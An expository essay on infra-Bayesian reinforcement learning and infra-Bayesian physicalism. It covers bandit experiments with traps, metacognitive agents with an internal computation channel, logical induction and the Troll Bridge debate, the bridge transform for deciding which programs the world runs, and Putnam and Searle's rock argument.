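Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe what they call the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian learner. It handles stateless problems with finitely many outcomes. It stores only the corners of each set, with their scales and offsets, because the other points never affect the worst case. To check it, they ran it with a single-corner belief on four two-lever bandit problems, and its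 choices and regret exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian agent.

Their next problem has two levers whose chances of giving a reward of 1 change at every step in an unknown way. The chance is always between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first lever and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second lever, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain that each lever's chance was at a particular end of its range, and some of these agents pulled the first lever, risking an average as low as 0.3. This is weak evidence against Bayesian methods because, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the ranges would also have pulled the second lever.

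They also ran Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box, a possible $10 in the opaque one and a predictor of accuracy α. Taking only the opaque box is worth $10α on average, and taking both is worth $(11 − 10α), so the first choice is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly on both sides of this threshold, but it had nothing to learn because the program gave it all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

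The most informative experiment adds a trap. One lever pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world there is no more to it, but in a risky world the better lever sometimes costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent gave no probabilities to "safe" and "risky" and prepared for the worse of the two. The greedy Bayesian agents, which always took the action with the highest expected reward, started with some probability that the world was risky. These are the median regrets at the end of the run:

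| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Even with Thompson sampling, the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior had a median regret of 595.2. So in dangerous worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior and as well as one with the right prior, without needing that prior. In mostly safe worlds, its regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's. Each pull of the worse lever in a safe world adds an average of 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 equals 99 such pulls.

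### Is the worst-case rule too cautious?

That last figure supports the common objection that an agent always planning for the worst might never act, because almost any action could lead to disaster.

Defenders reply that an infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over its hypotheses and takes the worst case only within each one, as Kosoy explains on AXRP, rather than planning for the worst thing imaginable. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.9 to the hypothesis that the chance of rain is between 0.1 and 0.2, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that the weather may do anything. Going without an umbrella then gives a loss of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28, which is less than the 0.3 from carrying one, so the agent leaves the umbrella at home. A hypothesis in which a comet destroys the town whatever the agent carries adds the same loss to both options, so it doesn't affect the choice.

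Learning also makes the agent less cautious. If its prior includes a narrow hypothesis that is true, the regret bounds ensure that in the long run it gets at least about as much reward as that hypothesis guarantees. In return for its caution, the agent gets a guarantee that holds whatever the unmodelled part of the world does, which averaging over possible worlds can't provide.

I find no flaw in this reply as far as it goes, but it moves the difficulty to the choice of hypotheses.

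Someone has to decide which uncertainties get probabilities and which stay open. In the trap experiment, Aryal and colleagues left "safe or risky" open, and the agent did worse in safe worlds as a result. If they had assigned probabilities to the two options, the agent would have been an ordinary Bayesian, just as vulnerable to a bad prior. If "the world is safe" were included as a separate hypothesis, the agent could learn that it is true, but only by pulling the lever that may be trapped and risking a loss of 1,000 each time.

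## Beliefs about the results of computations

An infra-Bayesian agent can leave part of the world unspecified, but nothing described so far allows it to be uncertain about what its own hypotheses imply. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows exactly which program the computer runs may still not know its output. The input might depend on a coin toss they didn't see, or the program might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, a calculation they haven't done. More thinking can resolve their uncertainty about the digit, but not about the coin. Uncertainty about the digit is called logical uncertainty.

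Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about the result of a computation. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Every statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. An agent with limited computing power can't meet this standard. The second component of Kosoy and Appel's theory lets such an agent have beliefs about programs it hasn't run.

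### Computational universes

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* starts with a finite set R of programs and a finite set Σ of possible outputs. A computational universe is a function y: R → Σ that assigns each program an output, which may differ from the program's actual output. Γ is the set of all such functions.

If R contains a single program that outputs 0 or 1, there are two computational universes, one for each output. Running the program would show which is correct. Until then, the agent can have any of the beliefs that infra-Bayesianism allows. It might give each output a probability of 0.5, put the probability of a 1 between 0.2 and 0.6, or be completely ignorant, in which case its set of distributions includes every distribution over the two outputs. Each additional program of this kind doubles the number of universes, so twenty programs give 1,048,576 universes, only one of which has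 every output right.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses the question "What is 7 × 9?" The answer is 63 in some computational universes, 16 in others and 42 in still others. Nothing could make 7 × 9 equal 42, but an agent that hasn't done the multiplication may be unable to rule it out. The same is true of harder questions, such as whether 13,872,901,381 is prime, or how a brain described neuron by neuron would respond to a certain experience. A computational universe assigns an output even to a program that never halts. Ogren reads this as "if this program halts, its output is such-and-such", which nothing could contradict because the program never halts.

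A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about computations and physics, in the form of an ultracontribution over pairs of a computational universe and a physical state. Suppose a safe opens at noon if the 87,653rd digit of π is odd and stays shut if it is even. A hypothesis that describes this safe allows only the pairs (odd, open) and (even, shut). An agent with this hypothesis can calculate the digit to predict whether the safe will open, or watch the safe to learn whether the digit is odd or even. The bridge transform is meant to answer the separate question of which computations the physical world runs.

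### An agent with its own computer

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy describes *metacognitive agents*, which have an internal channel as well as the usual external one. A robot's external actions might move its arm, and its external observations might come from its camera. An internal action is a command to run a program, and the internal observation that follows is the program's output. Kosoy first called this idea Turing reinforcement learning but dropped the name because "reinforcement learning" suggests an environment without traps.

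The internal channel connects histories to computational universes. If a history contains the command to run program r and then the output i, it is consistent only with universes in which y(r) = i. If there are three programs with two possible outputs each, there are eight universes, and running one program reduces them to four.

This is useful mainly because the agent can go beyond the outputs it has looked up, learning patterns that it can apply to programs it hasn't run. Kosoy suggests research on automata, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states, as one starting point. An automaton that checks whether a binary number is divisible by 3 needs only three states, one for each possible remainder, however long the number is. Some algorithms can identify an unknown automaton after a number of queries that grows only as a fixed power of the number of states. They need the automaton's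 output on any input they choose, and a counterexample whenever they propose a wrong description. The agent can get the outputs by running the automaton. If it uses its current description to make predictions, every failed prediction is a counterexample. The limit on queries therefore also limits the agent's mistakes.

Kosoy has also described how such knowledge could help in the outside world. Suppose a machine follows a short rule that takes an hour to compute, and the agent has one minute to respond. A much longer program gives the same answers in a second. The agent may learn the short rule from a few observations, but it can't use the rule in time. Learning the long program from observations alone would take far more data. With an internal channel, the agent can compare the two programs on many inputs when it is idle, conclude that they agree, and then use the fast one.

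The internal channel also changes the problem of nonrealizability, which arose because the agent had to run all its hypotheses. A metacognitive agent can consider the hypothesis "the world behaves like program p" without running p. Kosoy calls this putting beliefs about the world "inside quotation". The hypothesis is short to state even if p would take a million years to run, and the agent could quote the whole Solomonoff prior in the same way. If the world is computable, the agent can describe it exactly and be uncertain only about what the description implies. Nonrealizability remains, but it now concerns computations, because no computable hypothesis gets the output of every program right. The agent still needs sets of probabilities to deal with it.

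### Planning around traps

Traps make exploration dangerous, and they also make planning hard, even for an agent with a good prior. When there are traps, finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard, even with a few small, deterministic hypotheses. A fast general method for finding one would also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

Kosoy's claim is mainly about planning. A robot might not survive falling off a real cliff, but it can simulate the fall many times. If running programs does no lasting harm, the internal channel has no traps, and the agent can experiment there as freely as in a safe environment. If it survives long enough, it can learn most facts about computations, including how different plans would turn out, and use them to come close to the best policy for its prior. Kosoy adds that it could arguably use the same knowledge to improve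 its own learning algorithm.

Simulation can't supply missing evidence about the world. In the earlier example of two environments that reward opposite first moves, the agent can compute both perfectly and still not know which one it is in. An internal channel also doesn't make NP-hard problems easy in general, so the agent will plan well only where the problem has patterns it can learn. Kosoy has since sketched a more modest, "opportunistic" guarantee that if the agent's observations ever make some useful pattern easy to learn, the agent will exploit it from then on.

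All this depends on the assumption that running most programs does no irreversible harm. The assumption seems safe for multiplication, but Kosoy lists some exceptions. A program might exploit a hardware flaw, or simulate a hostile agent that finds a way to act on the outside world. An agent certain that computations have no side effects would take no precautions. Kosoy suggests randomising the exact code a little each time, which would presumably spoil attacks that rely on precise details.

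Physicalist agents face a further difficulty because they care about which computations run. Simulating a person in agony could be a harm in itself, even if nothing leaves the computer. Ogren worries that an agent trying to avoid this harm might not learn enough, and suggests making it indifferent to what runs on one trusted machine.

The assumption also brings back part of the Cartesian picture, because it implies that what happens inside the computer affects the world only through its outputs, much as in AIXI. This approximation is much more plausible for a computer than for a whole robot. But the argument about traps is a research direction and not yet a theorem. In a later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy called metacognitive agents increasingly important but said an in-depth analysis was still pending.

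### Logical induction

A theory of logical uncertainty with proved guarantees already existed. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, such as that of arithmetic, and revises the probabilities as a slow process proves theorems one by one. They treat the probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.3 is a price of 30 cents. The *logical induction criterion* requires, roughly, that no trader can make unlimited profits in this market while risking only a limited amount, if the trader's strategy runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days).

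Suppose the market always charged 30 cents for "the nth digit of π is a 7". About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sold one share for each n would gain about 20 cents per share, and the total profit would grow without limit. The price must therefore settle near 10 cents for large n, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits. Or suppose the market charges 70 cents for "this program outputs 0" and 60 cents for "this program outputs 1". A trader who sells both receives $1.30 and pays out at most $1. This can happen a few times but not forever, so the two prices eventually stop adding up to more than $1, often long before anyone could run the programs.

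Garrabrant and colleagues prove from a single criterion that the probabilities become fully consistent in the limit, and that the algorithm learns accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs without the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

Kosoy gives several reasons why logical inductors are not enough for a metacognitive agent. Their guarantees concern the accuracy of beliefs, while an agent needs guarantees about how well it achieves its goals. The guarantees also hold only in the limit, with no useful bound on how long learning takes. The algorithm learns from theorems that arrive in a fixed order, whereas an agent should choose which programs are worth running. The theory does not yet address whether the computation is feasible. Finally, a logical inductor doesn't use what it has learned to improve how it learns.

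Garrabrant and colleagues concede much of this. They call their algorithm impractical and write that it uses resources inefficiently, doesn't "think about what to think about" and has poor convergence bounds. The remaining disagreement is about whether a market that nobody can exploit is the right place to start. The two approaches may eventually be combined. Appel's work on infra-Bayesian regret bounds also uses a betting market, and Kosoy sees in it the outline of a unified picture.

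### Must beliefs respect logic?

Abram Demski has objected that infra-Bayesian beliefs need not respect logic. Beliefs respect logic, in Demski's sense, if they give probability 1 to whatever the agent can prove within some limit on proof length, and probability 0 to contradictions. Γ can contain a universe in which 7 × 9 is 63 and 9 × 7 is 36, and infra-Bayesianism itself does not force the agent to reject it.

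Demski's main example is a puzzle called Troll Bridge. An agent may cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses because of an inconsistency in its own logic. Suppose the agent relies on proofs and can prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then cross only if its logic were inconsistent, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to one. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to an explosion and doesn't cross, even though its logic is consistent and the bridge is safe.

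An agent that learns from experience might cross the bridge, because it would eventually discard any hypothesis that kept it from crossing. Demski finds this quite plausible for infra-Bayesian agents and doesn't claim that they would do badly. He objects that we would learn nothing from their success about how to reason correctly in such cases, and that a theory of rational agents should explain logical reasoning.

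Kosoy replied by asking for a specific situation in which an agent fails because it doesn't respect logic, and Demski did not offer one. Kosoy holds that good beliefs matter because they help an agent achieve its goals, so an agent isn't defective just because imaginary traders could exploit it through trades that can never take place. An agent can learn logical rules through the internal channel. If it runs many multiplications, it will learn that the order of the numbers doesn't matter, because hypotheses that include this rule guarantee a better outcome. A designer could also build in some simple rules about programs, but Kosoy doubts that any feasible algorithm could start with anything as strong as the ability to prove theorems in arithmetic.

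Demski granted that the trading criterion's weak link to an agent's goals is a real drawback, but thought the many attractive properties that follow from the criterion counted heavily in its favour. Kosoy's argument about behaviour is stronger, at least until someone finds the missing example. But the reply relies on metacognitive agents learning logical patterns fast enough to be useful, which still lacks a full analysis.

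### The agent's own program

A physicalist agent needs beliefs about computations because its hypotheses cover the machine that runs its program, so their predictions depend on what that program outputs. A Cartesian agent could in principle do without such beliefs, since its hypotheses take its actions as inputs. Kosoy and Appel therefore require R to include the physicalist agent's own source code applied to each possible history, which makes choosing a policy a question about that code's output. If R contains nothing else, each computational universe is one of the agent's possible policies, so there are 2²¹ of them for three pulls at the box with two levers.

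The agent can't find out what its program will output by running it to the end, because it is already doing that. It has to be uncertain about the output, but representing this uncertainty with an ordinary probability leads to bad choices. To evaluate an action, the theory keeps only the universes in which the agent's program outputs that action, and counts the rest as having no loss, like the wrong predictions in Newcomb's problem. Suppose pulling the left lever gives a loss of 1 and pulling the right lever a loss of 5, and the agent is 90% sure that it will pull the left one. Its expected loss is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the left lever and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the right, so it prefers the right lever, which is worse. If it were certain of pulling the left lever, the right one would have an expected loss of zero, and the agent would still prefer it. Dividing each expected loss by the probability of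 the action would correct the first case, but in the second it would mean dividing zero by zero for the right lever, as in the problem of the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills.

An agent that is completely ignorant of its own output avoids both errors. Its set of distributions includes one that assigns probability 1 to pulling the left lever and another that assigns probability 1 to pulling the right. The worst-case loss is then 1 for the left lever and 5 for the right, so the agent pulls the left one. For this reason, Kosoy holds that an agent can compare its options meaningfully only if it leaves its own future behaviour open, without assigning it probabilities.

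## Finding the agent in the world

An agent can have sensible beliefs about what its own program would output without knowing whether anything in the world runs that program. A Cartesian agent does not need to know this, because its hypotheses are about its own observations. A physicalist hypothesis describes the universe from a bird's-eye view, as Kosoy puts it in the interview with Filan, so the agent has to search that universe for the places where its source code runs. The agent should expect to observe the inputs that the code receives there. This only works if the theory can define "running a program" without implicitly reintroducing the bridge rule.

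### Joint beliefs about outputs and physics

A physicalist hypothesis consists of a finite set Φ of physical states and a joint belief Θ, which is an ultracontribution over pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a physical state. A physical state is usually a whole history of the universe rather than a snapshot. Each hypothesis can have its own Φ. In the example of the safe that opens if a certain digit of π is odd, there are two computational universes and two physical states.

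The connection between y and x matters most, and nobody has to write it into the agent by hand. The agent's prior covers hypotheses with many different connections, or none, and experience makes some more probable than others. Kosoy expects the right prior to be some kind of simplicity prior, though the 2021 theory did not define one exactly.

Θ does not yet specify which programs the world runs. Informally, Kosoy says that the universe runs a program if the universe would look different had the program's output been different. Kosoy and Appel make this exact by adding a third variable, α, the set of computational universes that the physical facts leave open. The theory counts the multiplication 7 × 9 as running if the answer is 63 in every universe in α, because the world then contains the answer. If the answer is 63 in some of these universes and 42 in others, nothing in the world depends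 on which is right. This could be the case if, for instance, nobody has typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator or laid out 63 tiles in a 7-by-9 grid.

Some cases fall in between. For example, two programs that each output 0 or 1 give four computational universes. If α contains only the two universes in which the outputs match, the world contains the fact that they match but not the value of either output.

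### The two conditions

The bridge transform turns the belief Θ about pairs (y, x) into a belief Br(Θ) about triples (y, α, x). A contribution θ over triples belongs to Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions:

1. θ gives weight only to triples in which y is a member of α.
2. Take any function s that turns computational universes into computational universes. Replace y with s(y) in every triple, delete the triples in which s(y) is not a member of α, and then ignore α. The result must belong to Θ.

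The first condition means that the physical facts can't rule out the correct outputs. If 7 × 9 is 63 in y, no calculator in that world can have determined the answer to be 42.

Roughly, the second condition requires that if the physical facts leave two computational universes open, swapping one for the other gives something the agent already considered possible. For example, an agent can't claim that the lamp on a machine has nothing to do with a program while also believing that the lamp would behave differently if the program's output were different. The deletions remove swaps that contradict the physical facts, since those swaps test nothing. Because s may leave every universe unchanged, θ without α must itself belong to Θ. The transform therefore adds beliefs about which programs run without changing the agent's other beliefs.

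Kosoy and Appel justify the definition mainly by its mathematical properties rather than deriving it from this intuition. These properties are easier to appreciate with an example.

### One program and a lamp

Suppose a machine has a lamp, and there is one program, which outputs 0 or 1. The agent is completely ignorant of the output. It believes that the lamp is on with probability 0.8 if the output is 0, and with probability 0.3 if the output is 1.

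| | Output 0 | Output 1 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Lamp off | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Here it is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5.

The possible values of α are {0}, {1} and {0, 1}. In the first two cases, the physical facts determine the output, so the program runs. In the third, they leave the output open, so the program does not run.

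We cannot claim that the output is 0 and the program does not run. This claim puts all the weight on α = {0, 1}, with 0.8 for "on" and 0.2 for "off". The second condition lets us replace output 0 with output 1, and no triple disappears because 1 is in α. After the replacement, "output 1, lamp on" has a weight of 0.8, but the hypothesis allows it at most 0.3.

Moving 0.5 of the "on" weight to α = {0} fixes it. The swap now deletes that 0.5, because 1 is not in {0}. This leaves 0.3 for "on" and 0.2 for "off", and the hypothesis allows both. The program therefore fails to run with probability at most 0.5, the total of the last column in the table. Kosoy and Appel prove that in every case of this kind, the maximum probability that the program does not run is 1 minus the total variation distance.

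A simple mechanism would produce these numbers. The machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it runs the program and turns the lamp on if the output is 0. On tails it turns the lamp on with probability 0.6, without running the program. The lamp is on with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the program's output is 0, and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if it is 1. Any machine with these probabilities must run the program at least half the time.

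But a machine could consult the program more often, or even always run it and then add noise to the lamp. The figure of 0.5 is therefore an upper limit, not an estimate, and the 2021 transform sets no lower limit above zero. The monotonicity principle arises because the transform never rules out that a program is running.

If the lamp has the same probabilities whatever the output, the distance is 0, and the program may well not run. If the lamp is always on for output 0 and always off for output 1, the distance is 1, and the program certainly runs. For example, any world that contains the safe, and in which the safe works, computes whether the digit is odd.

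A more detailed description of the world can reveal more computation. Suppose the machine always runs the program, stores the output in a register and then adds the noise. A hypothesis that mentions only the lamp allows a probability of 0.5 that the program does not run. A hypothesis that also mentions the register allows only a probability of 0, because the register's contents differ completely between the two outputs. Kosoy and Appel prove that adding detail in this way never makes the conclusions about which programs run less definite.

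Averaging hypotheses can hide computation. Under one hypothesis, the lamp is on exactly when the program outputs 1, and under another, exactly when it outputs 0. The program runs under both. But if the agent first averages the two with equal weights, the lamp is on with probability 0.5 whatever the output, and the program seems to have no effect. So the agent has to apply the transform to each hypothesis separately, discard the physical states, and only then average the results using its prior. Averaging first may also be impossible, since different hypotheses may describe physics in terms that have nothing in common.

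### Why a single distribution fails

The example relied on complete ignorance of the output. One might expect an ordinary probability to work as well, but it ruins the construction.

Suppose the agent assigns each output a probability of exactly 0.5 and believes that the lamp has nothing to do with the program. The transform should allow for the possibility that the program does not run, which would mean putting all the weight on α = {0, 1}, half with output 0 and half with output 1. But the second condition allows a swap that turns every 1 into a 0. This gives output 0 a probability of 1, whereas the hypothesis gives it exactly 0.5, so the condition fails. The only solution whose probabilities add up to 1 pairs output 0 with α = {0} and output 1 with α = {1}. The program then counts as running, even though the lamp does not depend on it and nothing else exists.

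The same thing happens with any other single distribution, including one that is certain of the output. Contributions with missing probability can put some weight on "not running", but their total weight falls by at least as much. A completely ignorant agent avoids the problem because its set already includes a distribution that gives output 0 a probability of 1.

Kosoy accepts that an agent can ask whether the universe is running a program only if the agent leaves the program's output open. If it already knows the output, as with 2 + 2, the answer is always yes. Physicalism needed infra-Bayesianism first because the agent needs the same sort of open uncertainty to ask which programs are running as it does to compare its own actions.

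### Where the agent is

If the world runs the agent's source code on a certain history, then the agent exists in that world and has experienced that history. This criterion replaces the bridge rule.

Kosoy's example in the interview is a room that may be red. The agent's program receives "red room" as its input and outputs which arm to raise. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts a red room, the agent compares the case where the program outputs "left" on this input with the case where it outputs "right". If the physical world differs between the two cases, the world runs the program on that input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. If the world is the same in both, the agent has no reason to expect one. The agent never has to specify where its camera is or how light becomes pixels.

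The method requires the agent to know its own source code. A program can obtain this by *quining*, a standard trick for writing programs that reproduce their own text. People can't do the same with their brains. Kosoy answers that a person who reasons according to the theory is carrying out a procedure, which can refer to its own text even if the person knows nothing about neurons.

Whether the agent can be found also depends on how much detail the hypothesis contains. A robot with disconnected motors still runs its program, but nothing visible depends on the program's output, so the program can't be found in a hypothesis that describes only the visible movements of large objects. The hypothesis would have to describe the robot's circuits.

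On this definition, the number of copies of an agent has no meaning. The world either runs the program on a given history or doesn't, or perhaps runs it with some probability. Kosoy defends this by comparing several computer setups. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies of an AI, and moving them into the same room shouldn't change that. It is less clear how many copies there are if one server calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or just has thicker wires. Kosoy sees no principled point at which two copies become one. There can still be several versions of the agent with different experiences. For example, a hypothesis may predict that the world runs the program on both "red room" and "green room", so that both experiences happen.

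I find the series a persuasive argument against counting hardware. It is less obvious that a world with a thousand people in identical rooms should get the same weight as a world with one, but the theory weights them equally by definition.

### Another policy, and false memories

To choose a policy, the agent has to work out what would happen under each one. In the naive method, it keeps only the cases in which its program follows the policy on every possible history, and counts the rest as having no loss. But this makes the agent take responsibility for copies of itself with false memories.

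For example, suppose a robot runs a free test on Monday, rests on Tuesday and pulls one of two levers on Wednesday. The left and right levers are equally likely to be the good one, and the test correctly shows which it is. If the robot pulls the bad lever, it loses 1. Now suppose that if the left lever is good, somebody also starts up a copy of the robot on Wednesday, with implanted memories of resting on Tuesday and of a test that favoured the right lever. If the copy pulls the right lever, the robot loses 10.

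Under the naive method, following the test has an expected loss of 0.5 × 10 = 5, because a robot that trusts its memories also trusts the false ones. Always pulling the left lever has an expected loss of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the robot ignores the test. More generally, an agent that has to allow for every way somebody might have invented its memories can't learn anything from them.

Kosoy and Appel therefore require the program to follow the policy only on *real* histories, and call the resulting definition "fair". A history is real if, at every earlier point in it, the world ran the agent's program and the program output the action that the history records. The history must also be consistent with the given computational universe, which rules out cases where the agent's computer has returned wrong answers.

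The copy's history does not meet this condition, because nobody ran the program on Tuesday with a result that favoured the right lever. The policy therefore no longer determines what the copy does. The robot leaves the copy's action unspecified and assumes the worst case, a loss of 10 whenever the left lever is good. This adds 0.5 × 10 = 5 to the expected loss of each policy. The total is 5 for following the test and 5.5 for always pulling left, so the robot follows the test.

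The continuity required here is logical, so sleep or an anaesthetic doesn't break it if the sequence of actions and observations resumes where it left off. The definition also doesn't exclude simulations as such. A copy that lives through a simulated week one step at a time has a history as real as anyone else's.

Kosoy and Appel call the definition tentative. Their one result in its favour is that the cases consistent with a policy depend only on what the policy does on histories it could produce. The main argument for the definition is that it should make learning possible. If an experiment can reveal which hypothesis is true without any loss to the agent, the agent should do as well as if it had known from the start. Kosoy tells Filan that simple guarantees of this kind look provable, but the 2021 work doesn't contain them.

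This definition completes the agent's procedure. The agent applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis and averages the results using its prior. For each policy, it then keeps only the cases consistent with that policy and finds the worst expected loss. It chooses the policy whose worst expected loss is lowest. The loss is a function of which computations run and what they output.

Kosoy and Appel check the procedure by applying it to ordinary Cartesian hypotheses. The physical states are then complete sequences of actions and observations, and the agent starts out ignorant of its own policy. Under the transform, the world runs the agent's program on exactly the histories that occur, and every policy has the same loss as in the Cartesian theory. If the agent also has a computer, this match still holds as long as the programs on it are independent of the agent. It fails if the agent simulates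 itself, because a physicalist agent should expect to experience the simulation, whereas a Cartesian agent would treat it as just another calculation. It also fails for selfish agents in some problems with predictors, because a predictor may simulate the agent in a situation that never occurs, and the physicalist agent counts what happens to the simulated copy.

### The towel, the factory and the simulator

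A physicalist hypothesis doesn't contain pixels, so it can't briefly state the exception that the laws of physics change when a towel covers the camera. It could describe the camera in physical terms, or refer to the agent's program receiving a black image, which means including the program's source code. Kosoy and Appel estimate that the exception lengthens the hypothesis by about the length of that code.

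This protection weakens as the program gets shorter. Kosoy and Appel also consider measuring complexity relative to the agent's own source code, which would put Cartesian and physicalist hypotheses on a roughly equal footing. Under that measure, the exception would presumably add little complexity again.

The improvement is clearer in how the agent reasons about its origins. The robot's chance of existing was 1 in 2 under the factory theory and 1 in 2,000 under the scrap-metal accident theory. Suppose that by relying on a supply of spare parts, the robot gains 1 if the factory theory is true and loses 100 if the accident theory is true. A Cartesian agent that gives the theories even odds expects to gain 0.5 and lose 50, so it doesn't rely on the parts. A physicalist agent's choice makes no difference in worlds where it doesn't exist, so it also multiplies each outcome by its chance of existing.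 It expects to gain 0.5 × 1/2 × 1 = 0.25 and lose 0.5 × 1/2,000 × 100 = 0.025, so it relies on the parts. The agent's existence now counts as evidence, in the sense that theories that make it likely have more influence on what the agent does.

Theories that predict too much also have little influence. If a universe runs the agent's program on every possible history, everything happens to the agent whatever its policy is, so the choice of policy hardly affects the loss. (One can invent exceptions, such as an agent that cares only about its own actions.) Hutter's endless string of binary numbers fails instead because it would be the same whatever the agent's program output, so it gives no reason to count the program as running.

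The simulation argument is the hardest of these cases to assess. Mu, the simulator in another universe, had an advantage because its record of Kappa's observations was easier to locate than Kappa's real camera. Physicalist hypotheses don't have to locate anything, so this advantage disappears. Kosoy and Appel claim only that hypotheses like Mu's are no longer overwhelmingly more likely than the truth. The cautious agent, which acts only when all its plausible hypotheses agree, might then be workable.

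I am not sure that even this follows. In the invented figures for Kappa and Mu, dropping the bridge rule cuts the ordinary hypothesis from 26,000 bits to 16,000. But the simulation hypothesis no longer has to single out Kappa either, so it may need little more than the 8,000 bits for the laws of Mu's universe, provided that somebody there simulates Kappa. It would then be shorter than the ordinary hypothesis by thousands of bits. That depends on whether very simple universes contain simulators who take an interest in ours, which the bridge transform does not affect.

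### Intelligence without an ideal agent

Kosoy and Appel define a physicalist counterpart to the Legg–Hutter measure, based on how hard it would be to do as well as the agent by luck. Draw a policy at random from some fixed baseline, and find the probability that it has a loss no higher than the agent's own policy. The agent's intelligence is minus the logarithm of that probability:

g = −log Pr[loss of a random policy ≤ loss of the agent's policy].

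The result is in bits if the logarithm is base 2. An agent has 10 bits of intelligence if one random policy in 1,024 does as well as it does, and 20 bits if about one in a million does.

Suppose an agent gets three pulls at the box with two levers, the box is deterministic, and a single sequence of pulls is best. Whether a policy follows that sequence depends on its choices at only three histories, so one policy in eight does. If the baseline gives every policy the same probability, no agent can score more than 3 bits on this task. Higher scores are possible on longer and harder tasks.

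The score depends on the baseline, the prior and the loss function. Kosoy and Appel suggest simplicity priors for the first two, so the choice of universal machine is presumably a problem here too. The score also depends on the agent's source code, because the theory uses that code to find the agent in the world and to determine which histories are real. A selfish agent's loss function also refers to the code.

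This last dependence is why there is no physicalist AIXI. The mixture that defines AIXI doesn't depend on which agent is acting. The physicalist theory can't score an agent that has no program, such as the uncomputable AIXI, because there is nothing to search for in the world.

If the measure were extended to agents with extra information built in, even information that no program could calculate, the ideal agent's policy would have to be best by a standard calculated from the agent's own code. Changing the code to improve the policy would also change the standard. Kosoy and Appel see no obvious reason why this process should ever settle.

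They expect a weaker result to hold once somebody extends the theory to endless runs. An agent could quine its own source code and search through policies by brute force until it found one within a small margin of the best. Shrinking the margin should produce agents with arbitrarily high, but never infinite, intelligence. They list proving this as an open problem.

### Can a rock run any program?

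All this assumes that there is a fact about which programs the world runs, which some philosophers have denied. In 1988 Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, and John Searle argued that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar, as Shagrir recounts. Searle concluded in The New York Review of Books that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". If that is right, a physicalist agent that looks for its own program will find it in every ordinary physical system, including rocks.

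The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives a simple version of the argument. A rock in the morning sun warms one degree at a time from temperature T to T + 3. If we label the first and third temperatures 0 and the second and fourth 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, like a logic gate that keeps inverting its own output. If we can choose the labels freely, we can match a changing object to any sequence of states.

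Few philosophers now accept that computational descriptions are trivial, according to *Computation in Context* (2024). Most restrict which labellings count. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) argues that Putnam's proof fails but shows the need for a proper account of what it means to implement a computation. Chalmers and others require that a system would also behave correctly in situations that don't actually occur. The logic gate would go from 0 to 1 at any hour, but a rock at temperature T in the evening would cool down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a recent proposal by Anderson and Piccinini that instead rejects labels that discard too much information. The rock's exact temperature reveals how far along the sequence it is, but a 0 or a 1 does not.

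The bridge transform gives a different answer because it uses no labels. If the gate's output on 0 were 0 instead of 1, the rock would warm up exactly as before. The physical distributions are identical in the two cases, so nothing about the rock requires the gate to run. Likewise, replacing WordStar with a different program would change the labels Searle needs but not the wall, so nothing about the wall requires WordStar to run.

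Chalmers's test depends on what a system would do in other circumstances, while the bridge transform depends on what the world would be like if a mathematical fact were different. The two can give different results for recordings. A film of a game played by a chess program can't respond to a new move, so it doesn't implement the program by Chalmers's standard. But the film would show a different game if the program's outputs had been different, so by Kosoy and Appel's standard, a world containing the film runs the program on the positions in that game. This seldom matters in practice, because the original game took place in the same world and a second copy doesn't change the result.

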